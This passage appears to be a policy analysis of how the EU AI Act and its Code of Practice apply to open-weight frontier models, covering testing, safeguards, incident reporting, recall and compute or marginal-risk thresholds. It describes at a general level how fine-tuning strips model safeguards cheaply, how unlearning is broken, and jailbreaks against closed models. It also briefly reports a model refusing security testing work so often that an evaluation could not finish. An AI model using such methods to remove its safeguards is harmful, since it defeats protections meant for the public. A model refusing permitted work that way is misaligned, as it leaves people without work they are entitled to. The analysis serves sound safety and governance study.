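Mistral and the three governments wanted to move the rules away from models altogether. In October, Mensch had argued in Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023) that safety is the job of those who build applications. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that the governments' November paper proposed codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first. Under these codes, companies would publish technical data sheets with information on their models,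 bias study results and intended uses, according to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*.

Safety advocates were mainly trying to keep general-purpose models in the Act. The Future of Life Institute had argued since 2021 that the Act should cover general-purpose systems themselves, not only the products built on them. In late November a group of AI experts warned the German government that people would regard the Act as a historic failure if it no longer covered foundation models.

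By then the Commission had already proposed a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). The December deal kept two tiers. The final Act waives technical documentation for open models, but only below the systemic-risk line. For developers below that line, it is in this respect more generous than several of these proposals. The coalition had listed technical documentation among its baseline duties, and the three governments had wanted at least a public data sheet. The negotiators met in private, and none of these public statements proposed the exact rule they adopted.

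## Applying safety and incident duties to weights that cannot be recalled

A developer that publishes the weights of a systemic-risk model has the same four safety duties as one that keeps them private. *Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, does not distinguish open models from closed ones. Most of the detail on these duties comes from the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice, which mentions downloadable weights in only a few places.

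The duties change a great deal once the weights are public:

| Duty | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The developer can test every version and cancel the release | Anyone can test the model, but bad results can change only later versions |
| Mitigation | The developer can filter data, train safeguards or delay | New safeguards reach only new versions and the developer's own service |
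| Monitoring | The developer sees all use | The developer sees use of its own service and whatever others report |
| Incident reporting | Includes theft of the weights | Includes harm from copies the developer has never seen |
| Protecting the weights | Full security measures | Ends for the published version |
| Withdrawal or recall | The developer can keep the model private | The developer can take down its own page, but copies remain |

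### Testing for the worst case

Signatories of the Code must complete a full risk assessment before they place a model on the market. Their testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's dangerous abilities as the people likely to misuse it. The Code lists fine-tuning as one way to draw out these abilities.

People who want to misuse a closed model can usually only prompt it. If the developer sells fine-tuning as a service, it can screen the training data. Anyone can download an open model's weights, so its developer needs to know what the model can do after someone has trained the safeguards out of it. *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well safeguards survive modification, notes that developers often test only the unmodified model, which can make the safeguards look stronger than they are.

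The European Commission's guidelines support this reading. One reason they give for the one-third rule is that the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such a large modification will change the risk. This implies that the original provider can foresee smaller modifications, at least in general terms, and removing safeguards is one of the most predictable.

The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Signatories also need independent outside evaluators, unless they can't find qualified ones or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A reference model must have been through the full process or have been on the market before the Commission published the Code in July 2025. If the reference model later loses that status, the signatory has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. Relying on a reference model is risky for an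 open release, because the developer may discover a problem long after people have copied the weights.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning before release.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers tested gpt-oss before publishing it in August 2025. They trained private copies to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems. They then compared these copies with other open and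 closed models.

The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below "High" capability in both fields. OpenAI's own rules require stronger safeguards for models that reach High. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the larger model did not reach High. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

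This is close to what the Code requires, and it is good evidence about gpt-oss in August 2025, because very few attackers could train a model as well as OpenAI can. But the tests covered two fields, while signatories must assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation; and loss of human control over a model. OpenAI also judged its own model against its own threshold. A worst-case test also becomes less reliable over time, because attackers' methods and tools keep improving while the published weights stay the same.

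### Safeguards that survive modification

The Code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", including fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how the developer releases the model. This standard is hard to meet for open weights because fine-tuning can remove a model's trained refusals, and anyone who runs the weights can leave out the separate programs that filter its inputs and outputs.

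*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) gives a fairly pessimistic review of efforts to build safeguards that are harder to remove. Some methods aim to make removing a safeguard nearly as much work as retraining the model. Others, known as unlearning, try to delete dangerous knowledge after training. Unlearning has tended to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and researchers have broken the leading methods with modest effort. Even when unlearning succeeds, a user can sometimes supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. Researchers have more recently looked for mathematical limits on what a model can do, but nobody has demonstrated this approach at the scale of a frontier model.

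*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) reports the most encouraging result, which came from filtering text about dual-use biology out of the training data. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on filtered data, then tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with existing post-training safeguards, and the filtering did not noticeably harm unrelated abilities.

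The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. They were also tiny compared with frontier models, and a much larger model might work out some of what the filter removed. Filtering probably suits biology better than cybersecurity, because much of the skill needed to attack software is also needed to write and repair it.

Data filtering also has to happen before the main training run, months before anyone decides whether to release the model. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a finished model would have to train it again for filtering to have any effect.

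Releasing the weights changes the argument that a developer has to make to the AI Office. Signatories may proceed only if they determine that a model's risks are acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for people circumventing the safeguards. The developer of a closed model can argue that the model has dangerous abilities but that refusals, monitoring and account bans keep the risk low. The developer of an open model can't rely on any of these, so it has to show that the risk would be acceptable without them.

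### Staging a release and reporting it

Delaying publication of the weights is the one safeguard in the Code that works for any model. A developer can offer the model through an API for a few months and watch how people use it before deciding whether to release the weights. Systemic-risk models can't have the open-source exemption anyway, so their developers don't lose it by charging for this preview.

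Signatories must update their report to the AI Office before they make a deliberate change that materially affects what people can do with a model. Publishing the weights after an API preview seems to be such a change, since it lets people alter the model and run it where the developer can't monitor it. The developer should therefore redo the assessment for an open release rather than simply reuse the one for the API.

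The AI Office doesn't approve releases. Signatories must provide their report by the time the model goes on the market, but they may send the full version up to 15 business days late if the Office considers them to be acting in good faith. In the meantime, they must supply an interim report that gives their reasons for proceeding but doesn't have to contain the evaluation results.

Letting developers submit the full report after release is reasonable for a closed model, because the developer can still restrict the model or switch it off if the AI Office objects. With an open model, the Office might receive the evidence three weeks after the weights became impossible to retrieve. The Commission could fix this by requiring the full report before developers publish the weights, which would delay most open releases by only a few weeks.

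### When weight security ends

The Code sets demanding security measures for weights before they are published, including a register of every device that stores them, encryption, background checks on staff and limits on who has access. At a minimum, signatories must plan for threats from insiders and from outside groups roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to EUR 1 million.

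These security measures apply until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. Guarding a file that anyone can download would be pointless, but developers usually hold unreleased versions of the same model, and the more natural reading is that those still need protection. OpenAI, for example, did not release its maliciously trained copies of gpt-oss, which would be much more attractive to a thief than the public version.

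Some security work still matters after the weights are published. If an attacker took over the developer's repository page and replaced the weights with a sabotaged file, thousands of users might install it. The Code's security commitment no longer covers this risk, but Article 55 still requires adequate protection for the model and its infrastructure. According to the European Commission's *Recital 115* page, this protection should last for the model's entire lifecycle "if appropriate". A developer would be wise to keep securing its accounts and to publish checksums, short codes that let users verify that a file is genuine.

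The Code also drops the security commitment for any model less capable than at least one model with public weights, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. Each strong open release can therefore remove the commitment for other signatories' weaker models, including closed ones. Those signatories keep their duties on evaluation, mitigation and incidents.

The exception doesn't specify how to compare two models. Kimi K3, for example, did worse than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the cybersecurity index that Mistral AI cited. A developer could have a private model that is worse than K3 overall but better at attacking software. Signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk, so they should compare models separately for each serious risk and not rely on a general ranking.

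### Monitoring without usage logs

The European Commission's *Recital 114* page lists monitoring after release as one example of how providers should keep assessing risk, and signatories of the Code commit to it, though Article 55 doesn't mention it. Monitoring is harder for developers of open models because, as Chae and colleagues point out, they often have no practical way to monitor or detect what others do with their weights.

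Many of the methods suggested in the Code don't need usage logs. A developer can:

- collect feedback and offer anonymous reporting channels
- pay people who find flaws
- watch software repositories, public forums, social media and known malware for signs of how people use the model
- support outside researchers and community evaluations
- gather information about breaches of its use restrictions

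Amazon could have found the altered copies of Ergo on Hugging Face as quickly as KIberblick did, but copies that people never post publicly are much harder to find.

A developer that also sells access to its model must monitor use of that service. But someone planning a serious crime has good reason to use a private copy, so the service's logs are least likely to include the most dangerous users. The logs are still useful for spotting unexpected abilities and accidental harm.

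Open release makes one part of monitoring easier. The Code requires signatories to give independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions of their models, which they can do by publishing the weights. The Code also requires access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer of an open model may want to share that version privately, or let evaluators make their own.

The Commission hasn't settled when the monitoring ends. Under the Code, it lasts until "the retirement of the model from being made available on the market". A developer could delete its download page and argue that it has retired the model, even if hundreds of copies remain on other sites. It could then stop monitoring when problems are perhaps most likely, so the better reading is that monitoring continues while the model is still widely circulated.

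### Incidents and deadlines

A serious incident, as the Act defines it for AI systems, is one that directly or indirectly leads to:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Commission's guidelines apply the same list to models and add serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its infrastructure, such as theft of the weights.

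Providers must report incidents "without undue delay". Signatories have fixed deadlines, which run from the day they become aware that their model was involved:

| Consequence | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental-rights rules | 15 days |

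Providers have to update a serious incident report at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal says it would have expected a clear field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The firm also stresses that providers only have to report what they know and can record any gaps. This helps developers of open models, who will often never see the prompts that led to an incident.

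The deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer becomes aware of it, so a developer could put off reporting by not looking for incidents. The Code reduces this problem by requiring signatories to review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and other companies how to report incidents. Developers that haven't signed must also keep track of incidents, but the Act doesn't specify how thoroughly they must look for them.

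### What recall means for a downloaded model

According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can request risk-reduction measures only after an evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious and substantiated concern, but the article doesn't attach this condition to requests for a withdrawal or recall. A provider that ignores a request can face a fine.

The Act defines recall and withdrawal only for AI systems. Recall means any measure "aiming to achieve" the return of a system to its provider, its removal from service, or the disabling of its use. Withdrawal means a measure to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market.

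If a court applied these definitions to models by analogy, withdrawal would make some sense for open weights, because the developer could delete its own uploads and ask hosts to remove copies. Recall would make much less sense, since a user can't usefully return a file and the developer can't disable it remotely.

The definition of recall refers to the aim of a measure and not its result, so a developer could probably comply by making a serious effort, for example by telling known users to stop using the model and offering them a replacement. A request to destroy every copy would be impossible to fulfil, and a fine for failing to do so would be hard to defend in court. The definition also covers only systems made available to "deployers", a term that excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A recall on the same terms wouldn't reach hobbyists or criminals.

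The developer can't solve this by changing the licence either. Restricting a licence is one of the Code's examples of limiting a model's availability, but Apache 2.0 grants irrevocable rights, so a stricter licence would apply only to later versions.

### A serious incident six months after release

Suppose a European company that has signed the Code publishes a systemic-risk model under Apache 2.0 on 1 March 2027. Someone removes its safeguards, using a tiny fraction of the original compute, and posts the result under a false name. On 1 September a criminal group uses this copy to break into a hospital's network. The hospital turns away emergency patients for three days, and one of them dies as a result.

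The hospital learns of the incident first. Under NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, it has to warn the national authorities within 24 hours, but nobody knows yet that an AI model was involved. On 20 September investigators find the altered model on a server the group had rented. The AI Act doesn't require them to tell the developer. On 27 September a security firm helping the hospital writes to the developer's incident-reporting address.

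Only the original developer is left to report the incident. The person who removed the safeguards is anonymous, and isn't a provider anyway because the modification used far less than a third of the original model's training compute. The site that hosts the altered copy isn't a provider either.

The developer should report the incident even if it no longer considers the altered copy its model. The Code covers incidents that a signatory's model "directly or indirectly" led to, and it requires the final report to describe any circumvention of the safeguards. That requirement would be odd if removing the safeguards ended the duty to report. Recital 115 also refers to harm caused by the "use" of a model, without limiting this to the developer's own version.

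The deadline for reporting a death would be 7 October. The Code's deadline for a cyberattack is shorter and would fall on 2 October. The guidelines cover only breaches related to the model or its infrastructure, and an attack on a hospital arguably isn't one, but a signatory should follow the Code. The two-day deadline for irreversible disruption probably doesn't apply, because the hospital recovered.

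If the copy had been part of a high-risk product, that product's provider could have had a separate duty to report under Article 73. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), does not cover incidents under Article 55.

The AI Office could evaluate the model to investigate the risk, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. It could download the weights and start immediately. It could then request mitigation or withdrawal, or start a structured dialogue and make the developer's own commitments binding, but none of these measures would remove the copies the criminals already have.

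**What can still be done.** Several measures would help, though not equally:

- *Warnings.* The developer can tell hospitals and companies using the model what happened and what to look for. This costs little and can start the same day.
- *A patched version.* Honest users may switch to a safer release. Attackers will keep the old one.
- *Delisting.* Hosts can remove the altered copy and block exact duplicates. This makes it harder for casual users to find, but anyone can upload a slightly changed version. The Act's definition of a distributor covers only AI systems, so a site that merely hosts models has no duty under it to cooperate.
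- *Help for defenders.* The developer can use its model to look for the flaws that the group exploited, share the results with software makers, and give hospitals free access to its tools.

Helping defenders is the most valuable of these measures because it works against every copy of the model, including those nobody has found. But it takes time because someone has to install each fix.

The developer must also reconsider its original assessment, and update its report to the AI Office if the incident seriously undermines its reasons for releasing the model. Other signatories with similar models may have to do the same. The incident could therefore change decisions about models that are still private, even though the model that caused it can't be recalled.

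It isn't clear when the developer could treat an incident as resolved. Under the Code, an incident is resolved once the signatory has taken measures to repair the harm, "if possible", and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. If mitigation meant removing every copy of the weights, which the developer cannot do, it would have to send updates every four weeks indefinitely. A more workable reading is that the developer must do what is realistically possible and explain what risk remains.

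### Whether the duties are workable

Critics of these duties have a strong practical case, because the developer has little control after release. If safeguards have to survive fine-tuning, and no known method ensures this reliably at frontier scale, a strict reading of the Code looks like a ban on openly releasing the most capable models. The chairs responsible for this chapter of the Code also say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to it, but a smaller lab could cross the compute threshold without having OpenAI's resources for testing.

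Supporters reply that the developer chose to make the model impossible to recall. Özcan and colleagues argue that developers should release weights only if credible evidence shows they can effectively mitigate the risks, and should otherwise offer more limited access. They point out that one company can judge a model too dangerous to release while another freely publishes a comparable one after minimal evaluation. On this view, a provider that can't control its model after release should be able to defend its decision to publish it.

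The supporters are mostly right about what the duties require, but the critics are right that these duties can achieve little after a model is released. The strict reading allows developers to release open models that are acceptably safe without durable safeguards, as OpenAI argued gpt-oss was. It would ban the open release of models for which nobody can make that case, as one would expect from a law on systemic risk.

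Cost is a better objection. The Code lets small and medium-sized companies write shorter reports and ask the AI Office for help with evaluations, but they still need to do the tests, and worst-case training takes specialist staff and computing power. The AI Office could reduce the burden considerably by building shared test environments, which would also make developers' results easier to compare.

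The hardest problem is how far ahead a developer has to look. Signatories of the Code must allow for improvements in a model's capabilities after the assessment, and state the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for proceeding would no longer hold. If one of these conditions occurs, the developer of a closed model can restrict access. The developer of an open model can't do this once the weights are released, so it has to judge beforehand how likely the conditions are to occur while people are still using the weights. The Code doesn't specify how many years that judgment should cover.

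## Licence, compute or added risk: where the line should fall

To qualify for the Act's exemption, an open model must have a licence that grants certain rights and must not be classed as posing systemic risk, a classification that depends mostly on training compute. Many researchers would rather base the exemption on marginal risk, the risk that releasing a model adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. Marginal risk is closer to what a safety rule should address, but it is much harder to measure.

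### Licence terms

An official can read a licence in an hour without the developer's help, and two officials will usually agree on whether it restricts use. A licence test also rewards developers for releasing models that others may modify and resell, as lawmakers intended. A start-up can do more with such a model than with one it may only study.

Open-source organisations care most about licences, though even their 2023 coalition accepted heavier duties for some open models.

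A licence does not affect what a model can do. A test based on the licence therefore denies the exemption to harmless models with restrictive licences and grants it to capable ones with permissive licences, such as GLM-5, which Z.ai released under the MIT licence according to *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. These mistakes are fairly minor in the AI Act, because the licence affects only the duties to provide documentation and appoint an authorised representative. They would be much more serious in a law that made safety duties depend on the licence.

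### Training compute

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. A regulator with the training records can also check the figure without first agreeing with the developer on what counts as dangerous. The EU and California both use compute thresholds.

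As a guide to ability, compute is weak. Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single Capabilities Index and gives estimates of training compute for some of the models:

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| Qwen3-235B (open) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 146 |
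| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| gpt-oss-120b (open) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 141 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 scored 22 points more than GPT-4 with about a quarter of the training compute. For scale, Epoch AI puts the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 at about 8 points. All three open models are below the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and GPT-4 is above it.

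The relationship between compute and score varies between companies as well as between years. Grok 4 used roughly a hundred times as much compute as Qwen3-235B, which came out the same month, and scored less than two points higher. Epoch AI labels its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but even if the Grok 4 estimate were ten times too high, the model would still have used about ten times as much compute as Qwen3-235B. Compute tracks scores better within a single company. OpenAI released GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b in the same week, and GPT-5, with about 13 times the compute, scored nine points higher.

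In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) agrees with Hacker and Holweg that compute tests miss dangerous modifications, and cites a 2024 experiment that broke a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. Removing safeguards mostly exposes abilities the base model already has, so this problem matters most for capable base models below the compute threshold. The index suggests there are now quite a few of those.

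### Marginal risk in six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out the best-known method for assessing marginal risk. They adapted it from threat modelling in computer security. One of their two worked examples is sexual imagery that people make of others without consent:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here it is mostly individuals and online groups altering pictures of people they know or of public figures.
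2. Establish the existing risk without open models. People had long used Photoshop for this, and a bot on the messaging app Telegram had already produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. Establish the existing defences. Social media platforms can remove the images, and a non-profit, Stop NCII, coordinates takedowns across them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk. Users can fine-tune an open image model on one particular person, and then even non-experts can use the result. Real victims had already come forward.
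5. Ask how easily society could defend against the added risk. Image models run on ordinary laptops, so containing them is hopeless, but platforms can crack down on the specialised versions and on the images.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how far misuse will move to anonymous or encrypted services.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk here, but not in the use of AI to find software vulnerabilities. Attackers already had automated tools for that, nobody had documented successful misuse of an open model, and defenders could use the same models with better access to their own systems.

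The paper also applies its six steps to seven published studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to bioweapons, and finds six of them incomplete. It adds that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but can't show on its own that open models increase risk. Several co-authors worked for organisations with a stake in openness, including Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, but the method doesn't look rigged, since it finds considerable risk in one of its two worked examples.

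The finding on vulnerabilities now looks doubtful. It rested on the assumption that the balance between attack and defence wouldn't change dramatically as models improved. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 Firefox security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users. According to the summary on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, the model turned them into working one-click exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Kapoor and colleagues had expected to revise their conclusions as models improved, so this counts against the finding but not their method.

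They also acknowledged some limits. The framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits, so it isn't enough on its own to decide whether to release a model. It covers only known threats and leaves out scenarios in which an AI system escapes human control, although signatories of the Code of Practice have to assess that risk.

### Choosing a baseline

Any measure of added risk needs a starting point, and the obvious one, the models already available, moves with every release. Suppose each new open model raises the yearly chance of a serious AI-assisted cyberattack by 5% of its previous level. A regulator that compared each model only with its predecessors might approve them all as minor. After 20 releases the chance would be

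1.05^20 ≈ 2.65

times what it was at the start. A regulator that had fixed the starting level and capped the total increase at 50% would have refused the ninth release.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls the gradual build-up of small added risks the "boiling frog" problem. It proposes first setting a stable level of tolerable risk, then measuring additions against it. It also notes that better defences can keep marginal risk low even as models improve, so total risk doesn't have to rise.

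*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they mean. A pre-AI baseline includes only the technology of an earlier time, for example 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the riskiest models already available. OpenAI used a post-AI baseline when it compared gpt-oss with other open models.

Some companies reserve the right to weaken their safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the research centre GovAI, gives several reasons why this could raise total risk. A company can't easily measure a rival's model or safeguards, so it may wrongly conclude that the rival is more dangerous. The number of accidents, such as those caused by bad health advice, depends on the number of users, so a second careless company causes more of them. And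 a single company with weak safeguards could lead many others to lower their standards at once.

*Marginal Risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attacks the marginal-risk approach as uncooperative. It argues that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so on a naive calculation each one's marginal risk is still a third to a tenth of the total, and that dividing an unacceptable total by five doesn't help much.

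Developers can reasonably object to fixed baselines. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that they could handicap careful companies if others go ahead with weaker safeguards, though it also recognises the danger of "risk creep". The objection is stronger for open weights, because a rival's published model stays available permanently, so withholding a second model of equal ability protects almost nobody. For the same reason, my 5% example would overstate the growth in risk if the 20 models were close substitutes.

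Comparison with existing models therefore helps judge a single release, but it can't be the only limit. A fixed ceiling has to come first, and choosing it is a political decision as much as a technical one.

### How dangerous open models were in 2026

Open models trail the best closed ones by several months, though the exact lag depends on the test. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general capability between January and May 2026. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a lag of four to seven months in cyber ability, down from six to ten months in 2025. In October, Epoch AI put the cyber lag at six to seven months.

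AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks against a corporate network, it did about as well as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

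AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. They found that K3 was well behind the best closed models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On average, it reached step 17 of a 32-step network attack, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 never took full control of the target in 41 exploit tasks, while the strongest models did so in about half. But in one of ten attempts, K3 completed the whole network attack by itself. A well-run company would be harder to attack than the simulated network, which had no active defenders, but a neglected company might not be.

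Price matters too, because an attacker can afford many more attempts with a cheaper model. AISI estimated that a full run on its simulated network cost $85 with either of two Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek also got less far, however.

The evidence on biology is thinner. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than US models, but it didn't check whether the answers were correct. SaferAI, a non-profit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks and reported that it refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Marginal risk depends on whether a would-be attacker does better with the model than with a search engine, and neither test shows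 this. Two studies from 2024 that Kapoor and colleagues cite found no significant advantage, but they tested much weaker models.

Closed models aren't perfectly safe either. The Next Web reports that another non-profit, Far.ai, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many topics) in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The cheap fine-tuning attack that Gomes cites worked through OpenAI's own paid service. The developer of a closed model can fix such flaws once it learns of them, so open release still adds risk, but less than it would if closed models were perfectly safe. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes the size of the difference as unclear.

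### What open models contributed

The tests of GLM-5.2 are an example of outside scrutiny. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own servers. Its report is dated 22 days after the model's release.

Some safety research, including part of the work of AISI's Model Transparency team, is impossible without access to model weights. Kapoor and colleagues add that developers of closed models regularly retire old ones, which prevents other scientists from repeating earlier experiments. Safety filters can also hinder research. One group that simulated online communities needed a model that would produce toxic comments, because real communities contain them. Even so, some major developers of open models impose legal or technical obstacles to good-faith safety testing.

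Defenders also use these models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during what The Next Web calls "OpenAI's breach". Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI finds this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both have a point, since a company with a good security team gains a lot from a model it can run privately on sensitive logs, but an understaffed hospital gains little until someone turns the model into a product and installs it. An open model may also refuse less often. Claude Opus 4.7 refused offensive-security tasks so often that SaferAI couldn't finish its cyber test, and a defender who needs to reproduce an attack might meet the same refusals.

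The clearest recent evidence for the value of independence from suppliers came in June 2026, when a US export-control order restricted access to two Anthropic models by nationality. Anthropic couldn't practically enforce that across a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide, The Next Web reported. A European company that had built a product on either model would have lost access through no fault of its own. Nobody can switch off a downloaded model in this way, which makes open models a dependable supply but also makes a dangerous release so serious.

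Gomes argues that open models help countries with few AI chips of their own. By the figures he cites, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing clusters by performance, and China has about 15%. Countries that can't train large models can still download smaller ones and adapt them on ordinary servers. This makes them only partly independent, because developers abroad still decide what to release next.

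The economic benefits of open-weight AI are plausible but poorly measured. The *International AI Safety Report* cites an estimate that €1 billion of investment in open-source software in the EU in 2018 produced €65 billion to €95 billion in economic impact. That estimate covers ordinary software, and Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight AI.

### Three models, three tests

The tests give different answers for real models:

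| Model | Licence | Training compute | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B: small, with a research licence | No relief | Relief | Relief, very probably |
| gpt-oss-120b: sparse and capable, under Apache 2.0 | Relief | Relief | Relief, on OpenAI's 2025 tests |
| Kimi K3: very large, but weaker than the best closed models | No relief | No relief, very probably | Depends on the baseline |

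Ministral 8B shows the licence test at its worst, because only Mistral's licence terms exclude it from the exemption. Mistral would have needed to train it on about 200 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, and much stronger models are free to download.

All three tests would give gpt-oss-120b relief, but the compute test would do so partly by luck. If a developer in 2027 used the same amount of compute to build a model that could repeat GLM-5.3's work on Firefox, and released it under the same licence, only the added-risk test would distinguish it from gpt-oss-120b.

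Kimi K3 shows how the risk added by a release depends on which open models are already available. In July 2026 it was clearly better at cyberattacks than GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model for them, so publishing it added risk. By the autumn, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash had both overtaken it on the cyber index that Mistral cites. Releasing K3 for the first time in December would therefore add very little risk, even though the weights would be the same. A law based purely on current marginal risk would reward developers for waiting until a rival had released a comparable model.

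### Positions and proposals

In July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. Technology companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), available on Microsoft's website. Its signatories include Nvidia, Meta, Amazon, Mistral, Hugging Face and EleutherAI. Google and OpenAI joined within days, although both sell mostly closed models (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). Anthropic did not sign.

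The letter argues that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers control over their own data. It concedes that they also carry "real and distinct risks", because modified copies are hard to trace or reverse. But it rejects a ban, arguing that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. It asks governments to fund computing power and shared datasets, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

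Many signatories sell chips, cloud hosting or applications and would profit from cheap models that anyone can run, though that doesn't make them wrong. The letter's bigger weakness is that it argues mainly against a ban and proposes no line between models that need special care and models that don't. It favours protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which is sensible for a product that its maker can recall. Released weights can't be recalled, so protections that wait for demonstrated harm may come too late.

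Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company had never advocated a ban, and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He doubts that wide access necessarily favours defenders. He fears that a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while vaccines and other defences would take years to deploy. He wants mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker ones. Anthropic sells closed models, so it too has a commercial interest, but his proposal would cover them as well. In June the company had itself made a marginal-risk argument, objecting to the export order partly because rival models already offered the same capability.

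Özcan and colleagues want openness to depend on demonstrated safety, and propose releasing models in tiers. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan argues that without substantial progress on standards, each new open model is an "uncontrolled experiment on the public". The timing of the K3 tests shows both the promise and the weakness of staged release. Testers published their results a week after the model launched through an API and four days before Moonshot planned to publish the weights, but they had no power to delay that release.

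*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* would base the amount of testing on how an open model's capabilities compare with those of the best closed models. Open models that surpass them would get the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continued monitoring. This directs effort towards new capabilities, but if closed models improve quickly, a dangerous open model could get little testing because it is six months behind. Tying the amount of testing to a fixed capability level would avoid that.

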